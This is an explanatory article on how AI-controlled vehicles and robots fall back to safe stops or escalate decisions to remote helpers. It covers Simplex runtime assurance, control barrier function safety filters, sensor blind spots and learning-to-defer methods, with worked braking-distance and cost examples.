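# Fallback and escalation in AI systems that control machines and vehicles

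## What fallback and escalation mean in a machine run by AI

Fallback and escalation are the two ways a machine run by AI copes with a situation that its normal controller cannot handle. In fallback, the machine brakes, holds still or pulls over by itself when that controller fails, has low confidence in its output or loses its connection. Escalation passes the decision from a fast local controller to a slower helper, which may be a larger AI model or a person.

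Most machines run by AI need both fallback and escalation, because the controller that can react in time is seldom the one that understands the scene best. A computer on the machine can correct a steering angle within milliseconds, but it has little room or power for a large model. Figure's announcement of Helix, a control system for humanoid robots, describes large vision-language models as "general, but not fast" and ordinary robot controllers as "fast but not general". Sending hard questions elsewhere eases that trade-off but adds a delay, and no answer comes if the connection drops, so a machine that can escalate still needs a fallback.

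### One decision at several speeds

*Fleet response* (2024), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes what may happen when a car reaches a construction site where the traffic cones stand in an odd pattern. The car sends a human agent a question about which lane the cones close. The agent looks at live camera feeds and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, rewinds them if necessary, and answers. Meanwhile the car keeps acting on its own sensor data, and the scene may clear before the answer arrives. If stopping is safest, the car stops, even if the agent has already answered. It may then drive on by itself or wait for a roadside crew to fetch it.

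Much faster control loops run beneath that exchange. A control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing, computing and moving, and its rate in hertz (Hz) is the number of cycles per second. Robot makers publish these rates more readily than robotaxi companies do. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the lowest layer handles balance and contact at 1,000 Hz. Above it, a policy (a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements) sets joint targets at 200 Hz. A slower layer interprets language and orders tasks. *Hume* (2025), a research design for robots, runs its fast part at 90 Hz and its slow, deliberating part at 4 Hz.

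For cars, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) drew a similar distinction. Operational functions, such as steering within a lane or braking for a sudden hazard, worked over milliseconds, while tactical functions, such as choosing a lane or overtaking, worked over seconds. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), keeps the distinction but drops the time scales and describes the functions by what they do. Working out which lane the cones close is tactical and can often wait for a person, but responding to a worker who steps out from behind them is operational and can't wait.

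Help at the scene can take minutes, compared with seconds for a remote person. During a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to move a Waymo car manually. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), he needed about 30 seconds to get into the front seat. He then spent nearly a minute in contact with Waymo while he disengaged the automated system and drove the car into a garage.

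Large AI models fall between these speeds. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. *RoboECC* (2026) reports that real-time robot control requires more than 30 Hz, while unoptimized VLAs run at 3 to 5 Hz. One remedy is the action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the model outputs at once and the robot executes. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) combines chunks with a model split into two parts. A large part in the cloud responds in under 160 milliseconds (ms), and a small decoder on the robot turns the response into movements. It takes about 250 ms to get from camera image to action chunk, but the robot receives commands at an effective 50 Hz.

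A robot can execute a new command every 20 ms while the image behind that command is a quarter of a second old. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, a 2026 paper on robots that share a model with the cloud, explains that what the cloud returns describes the scene when the camera captured it, but the scene may have changed by the time the robot acts.

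The robot can instead stand and wait for each answer, which costs speed. *vla.cpp* (2026) measured this on an industrial arm that picked up a cup and put it in a basket. The arm executed S = 25 movements, spaced Δt = 0.05 seconds apart, and then waited a time L for the next chunk. Its average rate should be about

f ≈ S / (L + S·Δt)

movements per second. L here includes the model's computing time, and it ranged from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds depending on the software and hardware that ran the model. The formula gives 18.4 and 5.1 movements per second for those extremes, close to the measured 17.7 and 5.0. In the slow case the arm spent about three quarters of its time waiting. That is tolerable over a table, but a car in traffic cannot freeze between answers. Google DeepMind offers the obvious way round the network in *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, a VLA that runs entirely on the robot, though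 a model small enough to do so gives up some of the reason for escalating in the first place.

### How delay becomes distance

At 30 mph a car travels 13.4 metres every second, so the distance it covers before a reply can have any effect is 13.4 metres times the delay in seconds, if its speed stays constant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way latency, the time the message itself takes to travel, of about 150 ms to US centres and 250 ms to centres abroad.

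| Delay | Distance at 30 mph | What takes about that long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 ms | 7 cm | One cycle of a 200 Hz policy |
| 150 ms | 2.0 m | A message one way, within the US |
| 250 ms | 3.4 m | A message one way, to a centre abroad |
| 300 ms | 4.0 m | A round trip at 150 ms each way |
| 5 s | 67 m | A round trip plus a person who looks, decides and replies |

The five-second delay is an assumption, and network latency accounts for very little of it. Halving that latency would save a couple of metres out of 67. It matters more that the car can stop while it waits. Braking firmly at 6 m/s², it stops from 30 mph in about 2.2 seconds and 15 metres, almost three seconds before the answer arrives. A delivery robot moving at a walking pace of 1.4 m/s has less kinetic energy, but it still covers 7 metres in five seconds, roughly the width of a two-lane road.

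Collision avoidance therefore has to stay onboard, and a remote person is useful mainly when the machine can request help early or after it has stopped. A stopped machine covers no more distance while it waits for a reply, but the wait delays its passengers and anyone stuck behind it.

### When stopping is safe, and when it is not

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can deal with a fault by shutting down, and fail-operational if it has to keep working. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) compares definitions in the literature, finds that both terms are used loosely, and offers its own definitions. A fail-safe system gives up its function and moves to a well-defined condition in which it poses no unreasonable risk. A fail-operational system keeps its function with at least normal performance. A fail-degraded system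 falls between the two and keeps its function with reduced performance, like a car engine in limp-home mode. Each label applies only to a particular fault or combination of faults, so it makes little sense to call a whole vehicle fail-operational without specifying which faults it can tolerate.

A robot arm bolted to a bench can usually fail safe by freezing, but an airliner in flight cannot. Hitt and Mulcare (2001), in a chapter on aircraft electronics, define fault-tolerant systems as those that keep operating safely and without interruption despite faults. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) gives the example of an airliner with two engines that can fly and land on one. Humanoid robots are also hard to stop safely, because a two-legged machine will probably fall over if its balance loop stops.

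The two properties can also coexist at different levels of one machine. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system with two electric motors and no mechanical link to a steering wheel. When one motor develops a fault, it fails safe by dropping to zero torque. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply less but still enough to drive safely. Even a car whose only fallback is to stop needs something like this, because it must keep steering and braking for the seconds it takes to stop.

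That manoeuvre ends in the minimal risk condition, which the European Commission's 2022 regulation defines as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, lists typical reasons for entering this state: a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the automated system, or conditions outside those the system was designed for.

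A minimal risk condition reduces risk but may not eliminate it. A car that has stopped in a live lane can no longer drive into anything, but other drivers can hit it, and it may block an ambulance. Stolte and colleagues conclude that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily a safe state, based on how one ISO technical report distinguishes the two terms.

An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) sorts the cases by distinguishing the condition a vehicle can attain from the one people should expect of it. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver, human or automated, could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane with hazard lights on is both attainable and all that anyone can expect. The same is true when a blizzard closes a narrow road. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may again be unable to do better than stop in its lane. But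 the road and the rest of the vehicle would have allowed it to reach the shoulder, so the automated system has failed, even if it did the best it could with the equipment that still worked.

The essay's argument for the distinction seems to me hard to reject, whatever one thinks of the new labels. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach, then every system that manages to stop has reached it, and the test excludes nothing.

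The loose reading would also blur the levels of driving automation. At level 3 a human driver must take over on request, while at level 4 the system must reach the minimal risk condition without one, so a level 3 car that merely halts in its lane would count as level 4. The essay concedes that its own account has difficulty separating the automated system from the rest of the vehicle, since a brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

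Standards and draft guidance so far allow a vehicle to stop in its traffic lane as a fallback. ISO (2024) recognises two basic manoeuvres, a stop in the lane and a stop on the shoulder. Draft UN guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lists stopping in lane among the possible end states. Even if each stop is cautious, many cars stopping at once can obstruct traffic. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars blocked intersections while their requests for human help spiked, The Spokesman-Review reported.

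### Who has the last word

Other components, and sometimes people, can intervene between the AI's output and the wheels or joints. Most designs use one of four arrangements, which differ in which component or person makes the final decision about a command.

An onboard checker can veto the AI's commands. Before each command takes effect, the checker tests it against rules such as a speed limit or a forbidden zone, and blocks it if it breaks one. A veto leaves the machine with no command to follow, so a checker is enough by itself only where doing nothing is safe. The checker also lets through bad commands that break no rule.

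Where the machine must keep moving for a while, a backup controller can replace the AI. The backup is simpler and easier to verify, and it takes over when the checker rejects a command. Engineers call this combination runtime assurance. Stolte and colleagues describe a related design from a German research project, in which the normal driving system continually produces a path to follow and an emergency path with a maximum speed along it. If the normal system fails, an emergency stop function called Safe Halt uses the emergency path already produced. In any such design, the switch has to happen early enough to leave the backup room to act.

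A remote helper can also advise while the machine decides. BSI (2023), the British standards body, calls this remote assistance and defines it as information or advice given in response to events, excluding driving, fallback and urgent safety interventions. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, a 2024 comparison of remote operation methods, includes methods in which the person corrects what the vehicle perceives, chooses among paths it proposes, or sets waypoints that it checks before following them. Waymo describes its agents' answers as advice that the car can use or reject. The European regulation also bars its "remote intervention operator" from driving, but lets that person ask a stopped vehicle to move to a better place at up to 6 km/h.

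Under remote driving, by contrast, the helper controls steering, braking or acceleration in real time. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025) uses a definition from the engineering body SAE International that gives the remote driver authority to overrule the automated system. Network delay then affects steering directly, and a lost connection leaves the car without its driver, so an onboard fallback matters more than under remote assistance.

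The line between advice and control is less clear than the definitions suggest. In trajectory guidance, a person draws the exact path and the car follows it. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) classes this as remote assistance but acknowledges that other researchers class it as remote driving. A stopped car with no plan of its own may also accept nearly any path that passes its checks, in which case the adviser has in effect made the decision. The draft UN regulation on automated driving does little to clarify the distinction. It refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a submission in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

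One vehicle can use several of these arrangements at once, each supported by a different kind of evidence. A proof can show that a backup controller will always stop the vehicle in time if the brakes, sensors and surroundings behave as assumed. Experiments measure performance on particular tasks, but usually with too few trials to catch rare failures. Companies disclose designs and figures that outsiders could not otherwise obtain, but they choose what to disclose. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that Figure gave neither error rates nor the number of attempts behind its video. Incident reports show that a failure can happen, and often how, but its rate can't be calculated without also counting the uneventful trips.

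## When a simple backup controller can be proved to keep an AI controller safe

Engineers can prove a good deal about how a controller that only brakes will behave, which they can rarely do for a large neural network. The Simplex architecture, a well-known form of runtime assurance, uses a proof about the simple controller to keep the whole machine safe.

Simplex began as a way to change a machine's control software safely while the machine runs. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes the method and credits it to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Lui Sha, who co-wrote that paper, set out the broader idea in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her dissertation under Sha, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system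 keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complex to verify, but a slow one has been proved correct. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts it instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

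A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct, and the machine can't take it back. Sha's solution is to check only whether the machine could still recover afterwards. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody has verified, proposes a command.
2. The checker predicts the state that the command would lead to.
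3. If the backup controller could still recover from that state, the machine executes the command.
4. Otherwise the checker discards the command and the backup controller takes over.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex software that performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by then had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

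Sha also says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the checker or the backup, and that the backup runs on time. If an AI crashed the computer it shared with its backup, the backup could not take over.

### The recoverable set

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define precisely what "could still recover" means. Let s be the state of the machine, such as its position and speed. Let β(s) be the backup's command in that state, and f(s, a) the state one time step after command a. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

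- R contains no unsafe state, such as a collision.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R too, so the backup never leaves the set once it starts inside.

The checker must switch to the backup whenever f(s, a) would fall outside R. If the machine starts in R, then at each step either the AI's command keeps it in R, or the checker rejects that command and the backup keeps it in R. By induction, the machine never leaves R. Since R contains no unsafe states, the machine never enters one.

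The argument does not depend on how the AI produced its command, so a manufacturer can retrain the network or replace it with a larger one without redoing the proof. The proof applies only if f describes the real machine and the checker has the right value of s, and R must be large enough for the machine to do useful work inside it.

Finding R is often the hard part. For machines with linear dynamics and linear limits, designers can compute a suitable backup and checker. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) says that no direct method exists for nonlinear machines, and that this has kept Simplex from wider use.

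### Working out when to switch

The recoverable set is easiest to calculate when the backup controller only has to brake. Phan and colleagues use a ground rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as possible. At speed v and with deceleration b, the rover travels v²/(2b) before it stops. It can recover as long as that distance is smaller than the gap to the nearest obstacle.

A vehicle at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² therefore needs 10 metres. A checker that waited until the gap was exactly 10 metres would act too late, though, because the vehicle keeps moving between the decision and the braking. If the checker runs every 0.1 seconds and the brakes act 0.2 seconds after a command, the AI's last approved command could affect the vehicle for τ = 0.3 seconds. In the worst case the AI accelerates throughout, at up to a = 2 m/s². The checker can let it continue only if the gap is at least

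vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

The first two terms add up to 3.09 metres, the distance the vehicle covers before the brakes act. By then the vehicle is moving at 10.6 m/s and needs another 11.24 metres to stop. The checker must therefore switch when the gap falls below 14.3 metres.

If the checker runs in a data centre with a round trip of 0.5 seconds, the delay τ grows to 0.8 seconds, the vehicle may reach 11.6 m/s, and the threshold rises to 22.1 metres. The vehicle would then have to brake for anything between 14.3 and 22.1 metres away, although an onboard checker could safely have waited. If the connection can drop, τ has no upper limit, so no threshold is large enough.

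The final safety check should run onboard, even when the command comes from a remote model. The check is usually small enough to run there. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026), a safety check for a robot arm took 2.2 ms or less in 99% of cycles on a laptop's CPU. A call to the vision-language-action (VLA) model it was checking took about 177 ms on the same laptop's GPU.

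### Checking a plan instead of proving the backup

Classic Simplex needs a backup controller that works from every state the AI may reach. Mehmood and colleagues drop that requirement in Black-Box Simplex, where both controllers may be unverified. The checker needs more computation, because it tests a complete escape plan at every step.

The AI proposes a command, and a planner adds commands to steer the machine to the side of the road and stop it. The checker simulates this sequence, or computes every state it could lead to if there are disturbances. If the machine stays safe throughout, and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever, the checker stores the sequence and the machine executes its first command. If the new sequence fails the test, or the test takes too long, the machine continues with the previous sequence, which has already passed.

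The safety theorem requires a correct checker and a safe initial sequence. The checker then replaces a safe sequence only with another safe one, so by induction there is always a safe sequence to follow. The Safe Halt emergency stop also follows a path produced in advance.

A checker that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, but the machine would never do anything useful. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a further result, which they call transparency. The AI keeps control at every step if its commands are always recoverable, the planner finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe sequence. Real planners and checkers will not fully meet these conditions, and each failure causes an unnecessary intervention.

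A simulation tested the design on 15 F-16s that had to cross a circle at the same time. When neural networks steered the aircraft without the checker, there was a collision. With the checker, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and fell into a pattern like a roundabout. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues present a later version in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*. They warn that the method suits a machine poorly if the checker often runs out of time, because performance suffers.

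### Giving control back

Once classic Simplex has switched to the backup, the backup stays in control. That suits an emergency stop, but a delivery robot that brakes for a pigeon should be able to set off again. In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) explain that returning control to the AI controller is difficult because the danger may recur and frequent switching can itself make a machine unstable. Switching back is easier than the original switch in one way, because the machine is already safe under the backup and the decision is less urgent.

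Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex offers two rules for returning control from the backup controller to the AI. The checker can simulate the AI for a number of steps and return control if the AI would not trigger another switch in that time, or it can wait until the machine is well away from the switching boundary. Either rule must require more than the absence of a reason to switch to the backup, or control would switch back and forth repeatedly.

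Neural Simplex also retrains the AI while the backup is in control. The AI keeps proposing commands, but the machine does not execute them. A simulation predicts the effect of each command, and the training penalises any that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set.

An experiment on balancing a pendulum shows why the penalty matters. Phan and colleagues replaced each dangerous command with the backup's command and trained some networks on the replacement. They trained others on the dangerous command itself, with a penalty. After a million training steps, they tested the networks from 1,000 starting positions. The networks trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable command in every test, while the penalised networks produced none. A pendulum is a simple system, but the result suggests that an AI trained behind a safety checker may be unsafe once the checker is removed.

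Luo and colleagues let a planner decide when to return control, and report fewer collisions and better performance than alternatives in a driving simulator. But their switch to the backup gives up some of the original guarantee, because it weighs a neural network's estimate of collision risk against the expected speed, and a high enough speed can outweigh some risk. Luo and colleagues say a real application would add a separate safety check.

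### How an aviation standard uses the idea

Simplex has also shaped how engineers seek approval for AI in aircraft. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards body ASTM, offers runtime assurance as an alternative to verifying a complex function before use. It mainly concerns drones. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of them from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, describe the thinking behind the 2021 revision.

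The standard adds an input manager, which academic diagrams often leave out. The input manager examines sensor data for errors and inconsistencies before the checker or the backup uses it. The backup, called a recovery function, may accept only data that has passed through this stage. The aircraft may rely on the system only in conditions where some monitor can detect the problem and some recovery function can deal with it.

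F3269 also sets two limits. The outer limit marks the edge of safe behaviour, and crossing it means the system has failed. Crossing the inner limit triggers the backup, so this limit must leave enough room for the whole recovery. Designers must therefore allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the manoeuvre, as in the 14.3-metre calculation.

In the standard's main example, the unverified controller is a human pilot. A ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force has fielded on F-16s, lets the pilot fly until impact is imminent, then takes over and pulls the aircraft away. It returns control once the flight path is clear of nearby terrain. Under the standard, designers should not use such a system to make up for a badly designed controller, and they should specify an acceptable rate of false alarms.

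### Changing a command as little as possible

Safety filters built on control barrier functions adjust the AI's command instead of switching to a backup controller. When a robot arm reaches around a glass, for example, the AI's command may be nearly right, and replacing it with a full stop would ruin the task.

A control barrier function h(x) gives each state x a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

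ḣ(x) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the machine can't cross. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to what the AI proposed. If the proposed command already satisfies it, nothing changes.

The braking vehicle shows how the filter differs from a switch. Let h be the distance to spare, meaning the gap minus the braking distance v²/(2b), and let α(h) = h per second. Ignoring the delays, the inequality limits acceleration to b(h/v − 1). At 10 m/s with a gap of 24 metres, the limit is 2 m/s², which is the vehicle's maximum anyway. At 20 metres the vehicle may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 15 metres it has to slow at 2.5 m/s², and at 10 metres it has to brake fully. Classic Simplex would let the AI accelerate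 until the last safe moment, then switch to full braking. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently, though a steeper α makes it behave more like a switch.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts such a filter, called AEGIS, after a VLA. A vision-language model identifies the object most likely to get in the way, a detector locates it, and depth cameras measure its shape. The system encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids, and h measures the distance between them. The paper sets α(h) = 10h, so the gripper may approach at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 5 cm from the obstacle, but only 0.1 m/s when it is 1 cm away.

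They prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if perception is accurate and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. In 1,600 simulated episodes, the filter raised the share without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered arm kept knocking obstacles into the way. Collisions still happened in about 31% of episodes with the filter. Hu and colleagues attribute these mainly to perception errors, and some to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover.

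Agarwal's study provides a partial test of that explanation. Agarwal reran the AEGIS code on the same benchmark, using a different model to name the obstacle, and found collisions in 30.75% of episodes, which supports the original figure. Agarwal then extended the filter to cover the wrist and forearm and to track obstacles as they moved. Across six conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, collisions fell from 65.62% of episodes without a filter to 27.27% with it. The benchmark counts any disturbance of more than 1 mm as a collision. When Agarwal counted only episodes in which the robot touched the obstacle, the rates were 53.85% without the filter and 13.17% with it.

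In the condition where the obstacle moved furthest, Agarwal also gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion, which no real robot would have. Collisions fell only from 22.44% to 18.43%, so perfect perception would have prevented fewer than one in five of the remaining collisions in that condition. The proof has other gaps here because the inequality leaves out the obstacle's own speed, the robot holds each command for a twentieth of a second, and the filter only approximates how the forearm moves.

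Another gap is that Agarwal's filter executes the AI's original command, and logs the event, when no command satisfies all the constraints. In Simplex, a backup would take over at this point. Agarwal therefore treats the drop in collisions as an experimental result and claims no guarantee for the deployed system. The filter also reduced collisions in a small trial on a real arm, which touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

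Some hazards, such as spills, are hard to define geometrically. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) trained a barrier function from data to stop a robot arm spilling the contents of a bag. Without a filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled it. A filter that switched between controllers prevented most useful movement, while the barrier filter removed the unsafe behaviour and left the robot able to do its task. However, a filter that makes each command safe can still make the AI perform worse. From one starting position, the barrier filter sometimes pushed the arm into situations that the AI had not met in training, and task success fell. Hu and colleagues saw the same side effect.

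### When the checker has the same blind spot

All these proofs assume that the state of the machine and its surroundings is known. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have the full state, and note that reconstructing it from partial observations is prone to error. If a camera misses a cyclist, a checker working exactly as proved will measure the gap to the next object behind the cyclist and approve the command because that gap is large enough.

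The problem is worse if the AI and the checker use the same camera. Suppose each would miss an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters. If their errors were independent, both would miss it once in a million encounters, but if glare on the shared lens causes the errors, both miss it at the same time and the joint rate stays near one in 1,000. The checker still catches bad decisions about obstacles the camera has detected, but it gives almost no protection against obstacles the camera misses.

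In 6 of 624 episodes in Agarwal's experiments, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name for the hazard, and the filter protected a different object. The overall collision rate was the same as with the correct name, so it would not have revealed the fault.

Some recent designs increase the overlap between the safety filter and the AI controller. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the VLA's attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence its output, to locate what the filter should avoid. This saves computation, but the filter may also miss objects that the VLA ignores. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a filter for mobile robots that needs only colour images, with no separate estimate of where obstacles are. It reports fewer collisions in simulation and on real robots, and leaves transfer to unfamiliar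 environments for future work. Such filters may well be worth using on a cheap robot with one camera, but they offer little protection if that camera fails.

The model of the machine can be wrong too. If a wet road cuts the vehicle's deceleration from 5 to 3 m/s² and the checker still switches at 14.3 metres, the vehicle will hit the obstacle at about 6.7 m/s. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) uses a backup designed to tolerate some physical faults and a monitor that triggers it when the machine departs too far from its model. The system can then survive a wider range of errors, but there must still be some limit on their size.

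Finally, the backup controller must be able to reach a safe state. A parked car or a landed drone can safely repeat its last command indefinitely. For fast fixed-wing aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in non-intersecting circles until a person intervenes, which is safe only while the fuel lasts. Stopping a car in a live lane may not be safe, and pulling over can cause injury, as it did in San Francisco in 2023 when a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

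### Independent sensors, wider margins and needless stops

The most direct way to answer the shared-sensing objection is to give the monitors their own sensors. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace system for taxiing an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images. The monitors make their own estimates using satellite navigation, inertial sensors and conventional image processing, and the system uses whichever estimate has the highest confidence. To test the system, the team trained a network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft on the runway.

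The three methods may not be independent checks. If the conventional image processing uses the same camera as the network, dirt on the lens will affect both. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, examines this kind of failure in its own taxiing study, where dirt or an insect covers part of the lens. Their design can feed the monitor data from sources other than the camera, such as redundant sensors or a pilot.

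The other reply is to assume the worst and switch earlier. For the vehicle at 10 m/s, the following assumptions each raise the distance at which an onboard checker has to brake:

| What the checker allows for | Gap at which it must brake |
| --- | --- |
| Exact sensing, dry road, stationary obstacle | 14.3 m |
| Distance readings up to 2 m too long | 16.3 m |
| Obstacle approaching at walking pace (1.4 m/s) | 17.7 m |
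| Wet road (braking at 3 m/s²) | 21.8 m |
| All three together | 29.2 m |

The margins for error, movement and a wet road are each reasonable, but together they double the distance. On a dry road with accurate sensors, the vehicle would brake for many obstacles that it could have handled later or steered around. This would delay passengers, and following drivers might not expect the stop.

He and colleagues found a similar trade-off on the runway. When they required the aircraft to stay within 30 feet of the centreline, almost no simulated runs passed, and at 40 feet about half did. With a loose enough limit, nearly every run would pass, but the aircraft could leave the runway and still pass.

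In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, overall task success was 60.00% without a filter and 61.62% with the wider one. Episodes in which the arm avoided the obstacle but failed its task rose from 1.50% to 21.94%, because the filter mostly turned failures with a collision into failures without one. How much harm this caution does depends on the task, since an arm that gives up beside a glass loses a little time, while a car that stops at a junction holds up everyone behind it.

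Slowing down is often less disruptive than stopping. Cofer's system has commands for normal speed, slow and halt. Going slowly shortens the stopping distance and gives the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. At 5 m/s, with all three margins included, the vehicle in the table could wait until the gap was just under 12 metres before braking, which is less than it needed at 10 m/s with no margins.

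Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the AI. They probably can for the runway, because surveyors have mapped the centreline and a satellite receiver can compare the aircraft's position with it. A car can't rely on a survey to predict where a child will step into the road. A radar or laser scanner can detect an object without recognising it, which may be enough for a checker that can only brake. But if the checker must also distinguish a child from a drifting plastic bag to avoid needless stops, it needs perception nearly as complex as the AI's and loses most of the simplicity that made the proof possible.

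## When asking for help is worth the delay, and how many helpers a fleet needs

A car that has braked for what may be only a plastic bag can decide for itself whether to drive on, or it can ask a larger model or a person. Asking takes time and occupies a helper, so it pays only if the helper is sufficiently more reliable than the machine. The machine should ask when

(p − q) × L > C

where p is the probability that the machine would decide wrongly, q is the same probability for the helper, L is the loss from an error, and C is the cost of asking and waiting.

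Suppose that in a given scene the machine errs 2% of the time and the helper 0.5%, that an error causes a loss of 1,000 in some unit, and that asking causes a loss of 10. Asking prevents an average loss of 0.015 × 1,000 = 15, which is more than 10, so the machine should ask. If the helper errs 1.5% of the time, asking prevents an average loss of only 5, and the machine should decide alone.

The machine is equally unsure in both cases, so if it asked for help whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, it would treat them alike. In fog, it might keep sending camera images to a remote helper who can't read them either.

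Where an error could injure someone, L is so large that the rule nearly always favours asking. If L is 1,000,000, asking at a cost of 10 is justified when the helper is better by just over a thousandth of a percentage point. But the rule applies only when the machine can safely wait, so it does not cover collision avoidance.

### Training a model to pass a question on

Machine-learning researchers study this choice under the name "learning to defer". *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a model one extra output, which means "pass this to the expert". The training cost is the model's own loss when it answers and the expert's when it passes. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows the cost of passing to include a fee:

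α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if not) + β

If a wrong answer from the model counts as a loss of 1, the first example has α = 1 and β = 0.01. The average loss is then 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015 for passing and 0.02 for answering, so the model should pass.

This cost is hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever the model switches between answering and passing. Researchers therefore train on a substitute that is easier to minimise, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explains, and much of the theory is about whether the substitute leads to the right rule. A substitute is "Bayes-consistent" if minimising it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, also minimises the true cost. That guarantee covers situations like those in the training data, so it offers little to a robot in an unfamiliar kind of scene, which is often where the robot most needs help.

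Later work accounts for the resources needed to train the system and inform its experts, which the basic version leaves out. Training normally requires querying every expert on every example to find out how each would have done, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) limits the number of queries. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and any extra information to acquire for that expert, before receiving the information. The same information can correct one expert's mistake but add little to another's prediction. For a vehicle, this could mean choosing between a still image and live video, and the better choice might differ for a person and a cloud model.

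### When a robot should query the cloud

A robot faces a stream of such decisions, and an earlier answer may still be good a moment later. In *Network Offloading Policies for Cloud Robotics*, Chinchali, Sharma and colleagues (2019) gave the robot four options at each step: reuse its last onboard answer, reuse the last cloud answer, run the onboard model again, or query the cloud. They limited the number of cloud queries to represent scarce bandwidth or a person's limited time. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good choices, to train a policy that chose an option based on how fast the scene was changing, how old the stored answers were and how many queries remained.

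They tested it on recognising faces in video. In simulation, the "cloud" was a human assumed to be always right, and the penalty for a query was 20 times that for running the onboard model. The learned policy scored at least 2.6 times as well as simpler ones. On a small robot computer with real video, its score was 1.6 times that of a robot that never asked and 1.35 times that of one that asked at regular intervals. It also scored 1.1 to 1.5 times as well as policies that asked when confidence was low.

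The scores combine errors with other penalties, using weights the researchers chose, so the exact ratios mean little elsewhere. The policy's decision to ask correlated only 0.52 with the onboard model's confidence. The policy also asked when the picture was changing quickly or when several hard-to-detect faces appeared in the background.

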